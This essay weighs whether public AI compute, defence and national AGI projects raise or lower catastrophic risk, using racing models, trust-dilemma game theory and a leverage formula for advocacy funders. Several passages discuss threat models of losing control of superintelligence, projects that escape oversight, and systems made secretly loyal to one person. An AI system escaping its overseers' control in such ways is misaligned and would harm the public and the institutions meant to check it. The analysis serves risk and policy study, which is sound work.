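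Epoch then estimated that spending on the Apollo scale could buy the equivalent of about 27 million H100s by the end of 2027 if the government also pooled the computing that private companies already had. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that was the industry's standard when the AI boom began. A single training run on all of these chips could perform about 2 × 10²⁹ calculations, roughly 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training used. On the trend at the time, companies would have reached that scale about two years later.

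The national project would need about 7.4 gigawatts of power, almost eight times as much as xAI's Colossus 2, which Epoch ranked in September 2026 as the largest data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. The difference in computing power would be greater, because Epoch assumed that newer chips would do more computation per watt. If Colossus 2 uses 700 watts per H100 equivalent, which is a rough guess, it has the equivalent of about 1.35 million H100s, and the national project would have about 20 times as much computing power.

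The two-year estimate is much larger than the six months that the simple calculation gives for the same annual budget, mostly because Epoch assumed that a huge amount of hardware would go into one training run. The simple calculation adds public money to everything the industry spends, including computing used to answer customers' questions. A government could achieve part of the two-year speed-up by ordering companies to pool their existing chips, at little cost to the budget.

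Companies have also expanded quickly since Epoch made its estimate. The four companies' planned investment for 2026 is about three times what an Apollo-scale project would spend in a year. A project that began now would therefore have a smaller lead over private industry than one that began in 2025, and it could no longer meet the 2027 date, because sites, power plants and chips take years to arrange. The estimate also covers only computing. Strict secrecy might slow a project by driving researchers away, and forcing rival companies to share their best methods might speed it up.

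The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a programme far smaller than an Apollo-scale project. Commissioner Michael Kuiken's upper figure was $30 billion over several years, about 12% of what an Apollo-scale project would spend in one year. A programme of that size could speed up AI substantially only if it used the government's powers over private companies' chips and electricity, such as the priority rating the commission recommended.

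### Academic compute, science and defence, and a national project

The evidence suggests that these three kinds of public spending speed up AI by very different amounts. For academic compute such as the NAIRR, the direct effect is close to zero, because even the task force's full plan would have cost about 0.06% per year of what the four companies planned to invest in 2026. The indirect effect may be larger, because students who learn to train models on public machines often go to work for AI companies. But companies can already pay very high salaries to attract people, and some of those students will work on safety.

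AI for science and AI for defence need separate estimates. Genesis would have brought AI forward by about a day at most if Congress had funded the whole request, and by less if much of the computing went to fusion and materials. The more serious risks are that the department's data will improve companies' general models, or that a future administration will use the machines for a different purpose. The Pentagon's infrastructure could bring AI forward by weeks or months. Even if it added nothing to the most advanced models, it would put more AI into military use, and these time estimates don't measure that harm.

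A national AGI project is the only one of the three that could plausibly bring AI forward by a year or more. It is also the only one Congress has not funded, so its expected effect depends almost entirely on a small probability that nobody has measured. If a campaign made an Apollo-scale project one tenth of a percentage point more likely, and the project would speed up AI by two years, the campaign's expected speed-up would be about 18 hours. That is nearly as much as if the campaign had persuaded Congress by itself to fund the $1.2 billion office.

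## Theory on whether a larger public AI effort raises or lowers risk

People who agree on how much a public programme would speed up AI can still disagree about whether that would be good. Some fear that it would leave less time for safety work and provoke rivals, while others want a lead that would allow time for caution. Each side's case depends on several premises, some more plausible than others.

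### Less time and more racing

The argument from lost time holds only if public money brings dangerous AI closer, safety research needs calendar time that extra money cannot replace, and researchers could use that time well. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) add in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AGI is faster and easier to build without regard for safety. They expect a race to divert both time and resources from safety research.

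The third premise is the most doubtful, because some months are more useful than others. William MacAskill, a philosopher at the research organisation Forethought, thinks the main danger begins when AI can fully automate AI research. In Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, he argues that progress could then be so fast that AI soon goes from systems that are easy to control to superintelligence, which might be very hard to control. If he is right, a month's pause at that point could be more useful than several months now, because researchers could study the relevant systems. Someone who accepts this might give up time now to gain a lead later.

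According to the racing argument, rivals will notice a public project, speed up in response and take fewer precautions. Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, who support a national project under strict conditions, concede in *America's Superintelligence Project* that the US could not hide the project's energy use and that China would accelerate its own work. But they argue that China is already racing, so an American project would change little. As evidence, they cite a Chinese plan, announced in January 2025, to invest 1 trillion yuan in AI infrastructure, which they value at $275 billion after adjusting for lower Chinese prices.

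But a country can build data centres without aiming for superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to build superintelligence first. They think Washington could create the race it fears. The Chinese plan came within days of the Stargate announcement, so it may have been partly a response to American investment, though a plan of that size was probably in preparation earlier.

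### How the racing model works

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows mathematically how competition can lead rational teams to take enormous risks. In its model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

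Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when *e* is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so a high *μ* means ability matters much more than recklessness. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice.

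Suppose first that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the cut brings a gain of *εse*/*μ*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the chance of disaster, at a cost of *ε*/*n*. Each cut also makes winning less valuable, so teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

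*s* = *μ*/(*en*), or 1 if this comes to more than 1.

Below that limit, doubling either the number of teams or their enmity halves the level of safety.

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', a weak team chooses less safety than a strong one, because it has little chance of winning unless it takes risks. A team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1. The most capable team always wins, so a disaster is likely only when that team is weak.

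If every team knows every team's capability, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. The second team could win by cutting its safety to just below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety, but it would then bear the extra risk itself. This stops being worthwhile once the leader's safety falls to Δ/*e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.3 and maximum enmity (*e* = 1), the leader's safety is 0.3, which means a 70% chance of disaster.

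The table gives the chance of disaster at maximum enmity, calculated from the paper's formulas.

| What teams know | 2 teams, *μ* = 2 | 5 teams, *μ* = 2 | 2 teams, *μ* = 10 | 5 teams, *μ* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everybody's | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal (high *μ*), because five teams are less likely than two to all be weak. Knowledge about capabilities usually increases the danger too, since a team that learns it is behind has a reason to gamble, and a leader that learns a rival is close has a reason to cut precautions. When enmity and *μ* are both low, however, telling all teams each other's capabilities can be safer than leaving each team to know only its own.

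The case where teams know everything also supports a version of the argument for being first. If public money adds 0.2 to the leader's capability, a lead of 0.3 becomes 0.5 and the chance of disaster falls from 70% to 50%. If the same money goes to the second team, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. If both teams get it, the chance stays at 70%. So in this model, whether a capability subsidy is harmful depends on who receives the money and whether rivals match it.

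### What the model leaves out

In this model, risk does not depend on how soon AI arrives. If every team became equally more capable, the gaps between them would stay the same and so would the risk. The model therefore supports the argument from racing but not the argument from lost time, although people often cite both together.

Armstrong and colleagues list several other simplifications in their model. It assumes that all teams feel equal enmity towards one another, that they know capabilities either exactly or not at all, and that they go straight to the equilibrium rather than reacting over months or years. American AI companies probably fear a Chinese victory more than they fear one another, so using a single number for enmity leaves out a difference between domestic and foreign rivals that matters for a national project.

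In *AI Arms Race*, a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one reader argued that teams will have to be safe in at least some respects to build something that works in the real world. Another wanted the model to include a government regulator. Both additions would reduce the risk. If customers refuse to buy AI agents that disobey instructions, making agents obey can help a company win. A regulator could stop the leading team from choosing a 70% chance of disaster, but only if it had authority over every serious competitor, and no national regulator does.

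### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the case for racing to build superintelligence needs two assumptions: that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. They accept both for the sake of argument and derive three dangers of racing from them.

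One risk is war. If superintelligence could neutralise nuclear deterrents, China would have reason to see an American project as a threat to its survival, and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. The US could avoid this only if China did not understand the stakes, did not know how far the project had got, or expected to win. If China does not understand the stakes, the US has no need to race it. A project of the required scale is unlikely to stay secret. And if China expects to win, the race must be close, which leaves the US no spare time for safety. Espionage does not solve the problem, because China would keep up if it could steal the technology and would have more reason to attack if it could not.

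Losing control of the system is another danger. A decisive advantage probably requires very rapid improvement, because other countries could catch up or interfere if AI improved gradually. But rapid improvement gives researchers the least time to develop new methods of control. Finally, a system that can overpower foreign armies could also let the few people who control it overpower their own country's courts and legislature, so a US victory might end the liberal democracy that the race was supposed to protect.

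Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers restraint if it expects the other to show restraint, and races only if it expects the other to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does. They illustrate the trust dilemma with payoffs of 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0.

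With those numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that the other will too. An inspection system could miss a lot of cheating and still provide that much confidence. But the result depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If that value were 9 instead of 2, a country would need to be at least 50% confident, and if it were 12, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of confidence would be enough. Anyone who thinks a lone racer could control superintelligence and avoid war should set the value much higher than Katzke and Futerman do.

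Their paper also gives an example in which racing is rational for the US. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, they will build it. That 10% is optimistic, since twelve current or former laboratory researchers told Gladstone AI that the chance of losing control was typically between 10% and 80%. If it were 30%, a 20% chance of China building superintelligence would no longer justify the risk, though a 50% chance would. A treaty that made a Chinese project sufficiently unlikely could also reverse the decision, even without making AI safer.

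The danger of war is perhaps the least certain part of the argument. Rendall and colleagues also worry about it, but they point out that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think the danger would grow if AI were visibly improving itself, and that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. Katzke and Futerman assume governments are better informed, but that assumption also makes a treaty possible.

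Inspections help in *The Manhattan Trap*, but knowledge of rivals usually hurts in the racing model because the teams there have no option of stopping, so they hurry when they learn that a competitor is close behind. A country that is able to stop could do so once it learns that its competitor has stopped. An inspection system should therefore reveal whether a country is keeping an agreement, and as little as possible about how capable its AI systems are. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

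### The general argument for being first

The argument for being first needs four premises:

1. Somebody will build superintelligence, or something close to it.
2. Whoever builds it first will gain a large and lasting advantage.
3. The US can keep its lead from being stolen or matched.
4. The US will use part of the lead to make the technology safe.

Clayton's remark about the risk of not being first depends on the first two. Aschenbrenner's version also depends on the last one, since he wanted the US to build a healthy lead and "cash in" part of it for extra safety work when AI began to improve itself.

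Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed Washington would treat safety as an important goal, while the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would have the right aims. He also assumed that the US could finish first without provoking an attack, then make China accept its safety rules or disarm it without unacceptable losses. A lead would allow the US to be cautious, but a project sold to voters as a way to beat China would be hard to pause even if its engineers wanted to.

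The Harrises think the US has no real lead to use yet. They share Aschenbrenner's view that China can steal from American laboratories, and conclude that faster American progress would for now help China at least as much as the US. They recommend slowing China's progress and securing American laboratories before developing superintelligence. Their evidence comes largely from interviews with anonymous insiders, so outsiders can't check how much China has stolen. But if their assessment is right, spending on chips before security has little chance of creating a lead. They also warn that if the project nears superintelligence without reliable ways to control it, pushing forward "could create more problems than it solves".

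A public AI effort would have two other benefits even if the US did not finish first. First, officials who work closely with advanced AI can judge it better. The Harrises were told that some laboratories prevent technical staff from speaking to the government and use their policy teams to filter what officials hear. Second, government money can pay for research on controlling superintelligence, which companies have little commercial incentive to do. The Harrises want a national project to reserve a large amount of computing power and talent for this research.

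Training officials and supporting safety research are both good reasons for public spending, but neither requires a national AGI project. A testing institute with access to company models could train officials, and legal protection for whistleblowers would let researchers speak to them. Congress could buy computing time for safety research without financing a new model. Advocates can therefore ask for these measures separately, and should not count them as arguments for the rest of a capability budget.

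### One project or several

Under the racing model, merging teams would usually be safer than adding another. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, examines whether that would hold if the US and its allies combined their leading AI efforts.

Merging Western companies' AI work into one project would remove the competition between them, though Hadshar and Davidson doubt the benefit would be large. Teams inside the project could still race each other, and regulation could restrain the companies without a merger. Competition can also improve safety, because companies look for faults in rivals' systems and publish safety research to appear responsible.

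Pooling computing power in one American project might lengthen the US lead over China and make a later pause feasible. But China might pool its own resources in response, perhaps more efficiently, and bureaucracy might slow the American project. One project would have fewer systems to protect and more government help with security, but it would also attract more determined spies. If it were large enough, it could employ more people and occupy more buildings than the separate companies would have, giving spies more ways in.

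Hadshar and Davidson worry most that a single project would concentrate power. When there are several projects, rival experts can expose misconduct, and several companies want to sell access to their best systems. A single project working closely with the government would remove many of those checks. Its leaders might be able to keep the most advanced systems to themselves or make them secretly loyal to a particular person. *AI centralization and the One Ring* raises similar fears but grants that decentralised development may make it harder to coordinate on high safety standards.

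Hadshar and Davidson find it very unclear whether centralisation would be good or bad, but guess that it would do net harm because it would concentrate power. They put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, so someone who puts it at 50% could accept the rest of their analysis and still reach the opposite conclusion. They say they could change their minds if it turned out that only a single project could be secured, that regulation failed to restrain separate companies, or that China could not keep up.

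The Harrises want to limit a project's power through something like the nuclear chain of command, where several leaders with different responsibilities must approve major decisions. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would hold once a project was powerful enough to ignore them. They suggest that a central project could limit itself to training and testing models, which several private companies would then adapt and sell. That would keep some competition in AI products without a race to train the largest model.

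Chessen and Martell reject the idea that AGI would be a "wonder weapon". They expect it to be useful across many fields, so the country that applies it most widely would benefit most. Their Apollo-style programme would be open and led by civilians, with money for safety research and diplomacy to avoid a militarised race with China. If they are right, there is much less reason to fear coming second or for China to attack an American project.

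Yet their programme would also pay for a national data infrastructure and a rapid expansion of electricity supply, both intended to help America lead in AGI. These measures come as one package, which could speed up AI even without a race. The programme's openness also conflicts with the Harrises' advice to secure the technology first. Openness is an advantage if the main dangers are militarisation and public distrust, but a serious weakness if the main danger is that someone will steal or copy a system nobody can control.

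### Differential progress

Differential progress is the idea that the order in which technologies arrive matters more than how fast they all arrive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dangerous AI capability will arrive in four years and a defence against it in six, leaving people exposed for two years. If a programme doubles the speed of all research, the capability arrives in two years and the defence in three, so people are exposed for only one year. If it brings only the capability forward by a year, they are exposed for three years. If it brings only the defence forward by two years, they are not exposed.

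MacAskill applies this to public AI projects. He would tightly restrict large training runs meant to automate AI research or chip design, or to produce other potentially catastrophic technologies such as engineered pathogens. He would let companies develop most other uses. He would also have governments encourage AI that helps people cope with rapid change by forecasting, analysing policy or finding agreements that benefit both sides. Governments could award grants and prizes, promise in advance to buy a useful system, or build one themselves.

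The approach is hard to apply when a capability has several uses. A company might adapt a permitted model to do prohibited research, and it is hard to say when a programming assistant becomes an automated AI researcher. MacAskill thinks enforcement could work because only a few companies could afford training runs above the threshold. Cheaper training methods would weaken that argument. Rendall and colleagues support technology that favours defenders, but say more research is needed on whether and how anyone can make superintelligence favour them.

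### Three budgets and the assumptions that change their sign

For each of three budgets, a few assumptions decide whether more public money lowers or raises risk.

| Budget | Lowers risk if | Raises risk if |
|---|---|---|
| Academic compute | Safety researchers get much of the time and can study large models | Most projects make powerful AI cheaper to build |
| Autonomous weapons | They mainly help defenders and people keep control of escalation | They make surprise attacks easier or shorten the time to decide |
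| AGI project | It replaces competitors, stays secure and can stop | It adds a competitor, provokes China or escapes oversight |

Academic compute is too small to speed up AI noticeably by itself, so whether it raises or lowers risk depends mostly on the research it supports. Companies already have strong reasons to improve their models and weaker reasons to look for faults that might delay a product. An hour of computing time is therefore likely to add more to safety research than to commercial research. Academic compute could raise risk instead if a university team published a much cheaper way to train powerful models. In the racing model, giving that method to every existing team would change nothing, but cheaper training could also bring in new teams, which usually raises the risk.

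The main concern with autonomous weapons may be how they change war, not superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues warn that automated warfare leaves leaders less time to think in a crisis and could encourage governments to delegate nuclear decisions to AI. A system that shoots down incoming drones is less worrying than one that searches for an enemy's nuclear submarines, even if both use similar software. Drone development has no decisive endpoint, so a country that comes second can still defend itself and has less reason to abandon safety than the racing model assumes. Armies may still deploy unreliable weapons if they fear an attack next month.

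*The Manhattan Trap* also leaves open whether this budget would raise or lower risk. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary AI, but they expect arms control for AI in general to fail because its military and civilian uses look so alike. They suggest separate agreements for autonomous drones and other narrow military systems. The effect of an American programme depends on whether rivals would have built the same weapons anyway. If so, it may improve defence without adding much to the race, but if it prompts them to build those weapons, it could make both sides less safe.

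Whether an AGI project raises or lowers risk depends on the most assumptions, and in the racing model, changing one of them can reverse the answer. Suppose there are five Western teams and one Chinese team, every team knows the others' capabilities, and *μ* is 2. Merging the Western teams leaves two competitors. If the merger also makes the rivalry more hostile and raises enmity to 1, the chance of disaster after the merger is 42%. That is lower than the initial 50% if enmity started at 0.5, but higher than the initial 31% if it started at 0.25.

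These figures leave out the extra capability that the merged project would gain by pooling its teams' chips and staff, which could lengthen its lead. They also apply only if the companies merge. If the government instead builds its own model while the companies carry on, it adds a competitor. With five teams that don't know anyone's capabilities, maximum enmity and *μ* still at 2, adding a sixth raises the chance of disaster from 60% to 67%.

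The case for a national AGI project is strongest if superintelligence is coming soon anyway, China is close behind and determined to build it, and the US government can secure the project, control the system and stop when necessary. The evidence for a determined Chinese effort is weak, and nobody has shown that a government could secure such a project or control the result. A multilateral project might provoke fewer rivals. Forethought's *Article Series* summarises a proposal for a coalition of democracies to build AGI under explicitly temporary rules. The coalition would share major benefits with other countries and reassure them about their sovereignty, but China would still have to believe those reassurances.

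## How to subtract capability spending from a claim of leverage

An advocacy group that takes credit for public safety money should subtract any capability spending it helped to cause. An evaluator needs to know how large each budget is, how much likelier the campaign made it, how much of the money only replaced other public money, and how much good or harm a dollar does. One formula combines them:

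N = p_s·S·(1 − f_s)·v_s − p_c·C·(1 − f_c)·k·v_c

N is the campaign's net value, and S and C are the safety and capability sums. Each p is how much the campaign changes the chance of funding. If a safety institute had a 60% chance without the campaign and a 70% chance with it, p_s is 0.1. Each f is the share of the money that only replaces other public money for the same purpose. A safety dollar does v_s of good, and a capability dollar does v_c of harm.

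The remaining term, k, is the total capability spending that results from each net public dollar after companies respond. It equals 1 if they don't respond, and the economic studies support a range from 0 (complete crowd-out) to about 2. Companies may respond to safety money too, for instance by testing their own models less because a public institute now tests them. Nobody has measured that response, so the simplest approach is to treat it as part of v_s.

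An estimate can easily count the same counterfactual twice, once in p and once in f. Whether the programme would have passed without the campaign belongs in p, while f covers only money that would have reached the same purpose through another public budget. For example, f_c would be 0 for money that the Energy Department moved from biology to AI, and 1 for existing AI funding that it only relabelled.

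### A precedent from global health

Charity evaluators have made similar subtractions for years. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) gives the example of a charity that pays $5,000 for magic pills, leading a government to spend another $5,000 handing them out. The pills save 1,000 lives, but the government's money would otherwise have saved 250.

Dividing the full $10,000 by 1,000 lives gives $10 per life. Counting the government's money at half its value, because its alternative use was half as effective, gives $7.50. GiveWell now counts only the charity's $5,000 as a cost and subtracts the 250 lives the government's money would otherwise have saved, so the charity saves 750 lives at about $6.67 each. The formula for N works the same way.

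In GiveWell's 2017 estimates, these adjustments multiplied a charity's cost-effectiveness by between 0.8 and 2. They never changed its sign, because the money that the charities displaced or attracted would have done some good elsewhere. The money that AI advocacy attracts may do harm, so adjusting for it could turn a positive estimate negative.

GiveWell also has a practical way to estimate f. *The fungibility question* (GiveWell, 2024) puts the chance that one of two large malaria funders would pay for a drug programme in GiveWell's place at 20% in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65% in Togo. GiveWell thought the money that funder saved would do about 14% as much good elsewhere. Multiplying each chance by the 86% of the value that would be lost gives an f of about 0.17 in Sokoto and 0.56 in Togo.

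When a reader asked whether such probabilities came "out of a hat", a GiveWell employee agreed that they were subjective guesses. GiveWell publishes ranges around these guesses and has sometimes later checked whether programmes it declined to fund got money elsewhere. AI funders could likewise list the requests that advocates dropped and check whether governments paid for them anyway.

The formula for N leaves out the value of whatever else the government would have bought, which GiveWell includes. If a new safety institute takes money from cancer research, somebody who cares about more than AI should also subtract the value of the lost research.

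### The break-even ratio

Nobody knows v_s or v_c, but the sign of N depends only on the ratio between them. When N is zero, the good and the harm are equal:

p_s·S·(1 − f_s)·v_s = p_c·C·(1 − f_c)·k·v_c

Dividing both sides by v_s, and by everything that multiplies v_c, gives the break-even ratio:

v_c/v_s = [p_s·S·(1 − f_s)] / [p_c·C·(1 − f_c)·k]

The campaign does net good if the true ratio of harm to good is below this break-even ratio, and net harm if it is above. If the campaign makes capability spending less likely, p_c is negative and there is no break-even ratio. The campaign then does good on both counts, provided that capability spending is harmful.

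For a joint package that passes or fails as a whole, p_s and p_c are equal and cancel out. The sign of the net effect then depends on the mix of spending, regardless of how much influence the campaign had. Canada's 2024 budget allocated about 36 times as much to computing power as to safety. Assuming no displacement and no private response, the break-even ratio is therefore about 1/36. A campaigner who made the whole package more likely did net harm if a capability dollar does more than 1/36 as much harm as a safety dollar does good.

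### An invented example

Suppose a $5 million campaign makes a $100 million safety programme 10 percentage points more likely and a $2 billion compute programme 2 points more likely. These numbers are invented.

| | Safety | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | $100 million | $2 billion |
| Added chance of funding (p) | 10 points | 2 points |
| Expected money before adjustment | $10 million | $40 million |
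| Share that replaces other public money (f) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Total spending per net public dollar (k) | Not used | 1.2 |
| Expected effective money | $8 million | $24 million |

The campaign could report gross leverage of 10, because it spent $5 million to move an expected $50 million of public money, but four fifths of that public money is for compute. Effective safety leverage is only 1.6 ($8 million divided by $5 million), and the break-even ratio is 8/24, or one third.

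If the campaign instead made the compute programme 20 percentage points more likely, gross leverage would rise to 82, expected capability spending would be $240 million, and the break-even ratio would fall to one thirtieth. The campaign would look far more successful but would be much more likely to do harm. The next table gives N for both cases, in dollars of safety spending.

| True v_c/v_s | Compute 2 points more likely | Compute 20 points more likely |
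|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 | −$72 million |
| 1/5 | +$3.2 million | −$40 million |
| 1/30 | +$7.2 million | 0 |
| 1/100 | +$7.8 million | +$5.6 million |

If a dollar of capability spending does one hundredth as much harm as a dollar of safety spending does good, the campaign clearly does more good than harm in either case.

But the campaign can have a positive N and still be a poor use of $5 million. If the ratio is one fifth and the campaign makes compute 2 points more likely, it is worth $3.2 million of safety spending, so the funder would do better to give the $5 million directly to safety research of the same quality. The campaign is the better choice only if the true ratio is below one eighth, or below one eightieth if the campaign makes compute 20 points more likely.

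### A real claim from Australia

Australia's AI Safety Institute shows how far these corrections can reduce a leverage figure. The government announced the institute in November 2025, with A$29.9 million of funding. Campaigners said the government was responding to calls the country's AI safety community had made since 2023 (Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government’s AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025)). Good Ancestors, a non-profit, did much of this advocacy. Open Philanthropy recommended $582,000 over two years for the group's work (*Good Ancestors Policy Global Catastrophic Risks Advocacy*).

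At 65 US cents to the Australian dollar, the institute's funding is worth about US$19.4 million, which suggests gross leverage of 33. But Australia had already promised an institute at the 2024 Seoul summit, as the campaigners pointed out in *Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign*. If, as a guess, the campaign made the funding 20 percentage points more likely and 30% of the money replaced other safety spending, leverage falls to about 4.7. The real figure could be higher or lower, because the grants also paid for work on other policies and other people campaigned for the institute.

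The campaigners formally asked only for safety measures, but Good Ancestors' *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* opened by calling AI a major economic force and listed the privately funded Stargate project among the resources that leading nations were committing. A later article, *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* (2026), asked for up to A$100 million a year and promised that Australia could lead a fast-growing industry. A treasury official could use the same arguments to support the Australian Academy of Science's proposal to spend A$2 billion on high-performance computing over ten years.

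If the arguments made that proposal even one percentage point more likely, they added A$20 million of expected capability spending, compared with about A$4 million of expected safety spending by the guesses above. There is no evidence that they made it more likely, and much of the computing would go to other sciences.

### Which inputs decide the sign

The next table changes one input of the invented example at a time and leaves the others alone.

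| Input and starting value | Range | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on chance of compute (p_c), 2 points | 0.2 to 20 points | 3.3 to 0.03 |
| Displaced compute money (f_c), 0.5 | 0.9 to 0 | 1.7 to 0.17 |
| Private response (k), 1.2 | 0.2 to 2 | 2 to 0.2 |
| Effect on chance of safety money (p_s), 10 points | 20 to 5 points | 0.67 to 0.17 |
| Displaced safety money (f_s), 0.2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.42 to 0.21 |

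Appropriations show S and C, and earlier spending plans help to estimate f. But p_c has by far the largest effect on the result, and case histories provide little evidence about it. If eight independent campaigns had each been followed by no new capability programme, an evaluator could be 95% confident only that such campaigns raise the chance of one by no more than about 31 percentage points. Lowering that limit to 2 points would take about 150 such campaigns. Real campaigns also overlap, so they provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

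Forecasts give a tighter limit, because the chance a campaign adds to a programme cannot exceed the programme's total chance. If good forecasters put the chance of a national AGI project at 1% after hearing about the campaign, p_c is at most 1 percentage point, and that point also includes the effects of all the other lobbyists, officials and companies. A funder could collect such forecasts before a campaign starts and again after it ends. The difference would still include the effects of news events, but it would be a better estimate than the campaign's own guess about its effect.

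Campaigns do make such guesses. In *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, the campaign group ControlAI estimated the cost of a chance at banning artificial superintelligence. One reader objected that the headline's only support was a footnote in which the group described reaching its probabilities "mostly by gut feeling", and asked to see whether its past forecasts had been accurate. ControlAI then changed the title. The estimate of a 10-point effect may be right, but multiplying it by the value of preventing extinction does not produce a measurement.

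The true v_c/v_s looks impossible to estimate, but the part that comes from speeding up AI is easier to think about in terms of time. At the 2026 level and growth rate of private investment, an extra $1 billion of capability spending brings AI forward by about 21 hours, or 1/414 of a year. The evaluator can then ask how much extra safety spending, at today's value per dollar, would make up for AI arriving a year sooner. If the answer is $10 billion, v_c/v_s is 10/414, or about 1/41, and if it is $100 billion, v_c/v_s is about 1/4.

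The invented campaign's break-even ratio of one third corresponds to valuing a year at $138 billion of safety spending. That would be very high, though someone who thinks safety research needs time much more than money might accept it. At a ratio of one thirtieth, the year only has to be worth about $14 billion.

This method covers only the harm from speeding up AI. Slower growth in private investment would raise the ratio. An AGI project might speed up AI much more per dollar than academic compute would, so it should have its own term in the formula.

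### Expected value

One way to handle the remaining uncertainty is to give every input a probability distribution and calculate the average N. A common mistake is to use the most likely value of each input. Suppose there's a 90% chance that the campaign makes compute half a percentage point more likely, and a 10% chance that it makes it 20 points more likely. Using the most likely value, half a point, gives a break-even ratio of 1.3. The average is 2.45 points, which lowers the ratio to 0.27, because the 10% chance of a large backfire accounts for most of the expected harm.

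Inputs can also be correlated. Governments that are easy to frighten into building AI may also be the ones that build it recklessly. Suppose p_c is equally likely to be 0 or 4 points, and v_c/v_s is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3. If the two are independent, the invented campaign has an expected value of $3.2 million of safety spending. If the high values always occur together, the expected value falls to $0.8 million.

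Expected value gives a definite answer and lets a funder compare unlike grants. But two careful people can start with different probability distributions, get estimates with opposite signs, and have no evidence that would settle their disagreement.

### A range with no single estimate

In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about consequences. Helping an old lady across the road might change who meets whom and lead to the birth of a future dictator, but so might not helping her. The two possibilities are equally plausible, so they cancel out in expectation. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks it gives no reason to worry.

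Complex cluelessness has three conditions: there are reasons to think one action would have much better indirect effects, different reasons to think the alternative would, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is a charity that distributes bednets, whose effects on population size could matter more than the lives it saves directly and could be good or bad. Advocacy that might produce either a testing institute or an AGI programme meets the same conditions. The reasons for each outcome are different in kind, so it would be a mistake to assume they cancel out.

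Trammell (2019), in *Simplifying cluelessness*, points out that being clueless is more than facing a wide spread of possible outcomes. A gambler faces one too but knows the odds. Greaves explores the idea that a clueless person should hold a set of probability estimates and refuse to choose among them. In the invented example, the set might include every p_c from 0.2 to 20 points and every v_c/v_s from one hundredth to one third. N then runs from about +$8 million to −$72 million, so funding the campaign looks good on some estimates and bad on others.

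Greaves considers three rules for acting on such a set, none of which settles whether the funder should fund or refuse. A liberal rule permits an action unless some alternative is better on every estimate, so it allows both funding and refusing. A restrictive rule permits an action only if no alternative is better on any estimate, so it allows neither. Under the third rule, which she finds the most promising explanation of why such choices feel so uncomfortable, it is indeterminate which action is permissible.

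She is also unsure how deep the problem goes. Choosing a job or deciding whether to raise taxes has the same structure, and most people do both without being paralysed. Perhaps rational people have to settle on one set of probabilities, which leads back to expected value. A reader discussing *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* agreed, arguing that people's average estimates for different problems will surely differ even when they are very uncertain.

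*Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* goes further and argues that cluelessness has almost no bearing on decisions, and that studying the distant effects of bednets is a poor use of time. The argument is more persuasive for bednets, which donors choose for their immediate benefits, than for AI advocacy, where the uncertain effect on government is the whole purpose.

The range is most useful for redesigning a campaign. If a different request could keep p_c below 0.2 points without losing any safety money, N would be positive under every estimate in the set, so the funder would no longer need to know which estimate was right.

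### A cap on acceptable downside

A funder can also refuse any grant with too large a chance of serious harm, whatever its expected value. Suppose a funder refuses grants with more than a 1% chance of harm at least as bad as losing $100 million of safety spending. In the invented example, with a true ratio of one fifth, the compute programme would do $240 million of harm if it passed. The campaign makes it 2 percentage points more likely to pass, so the funder would refuse the campaign even though its expected value is positive. With a ratio of one hundredth, the harm would be only $12 million, and the campaign would be acceptable.

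A cap protects the funder against overconfidence about small probabilities. It makes most sense for a national AGI project, where a mistake could be irreversible, and less for a small academic computing programme that a later government could close.

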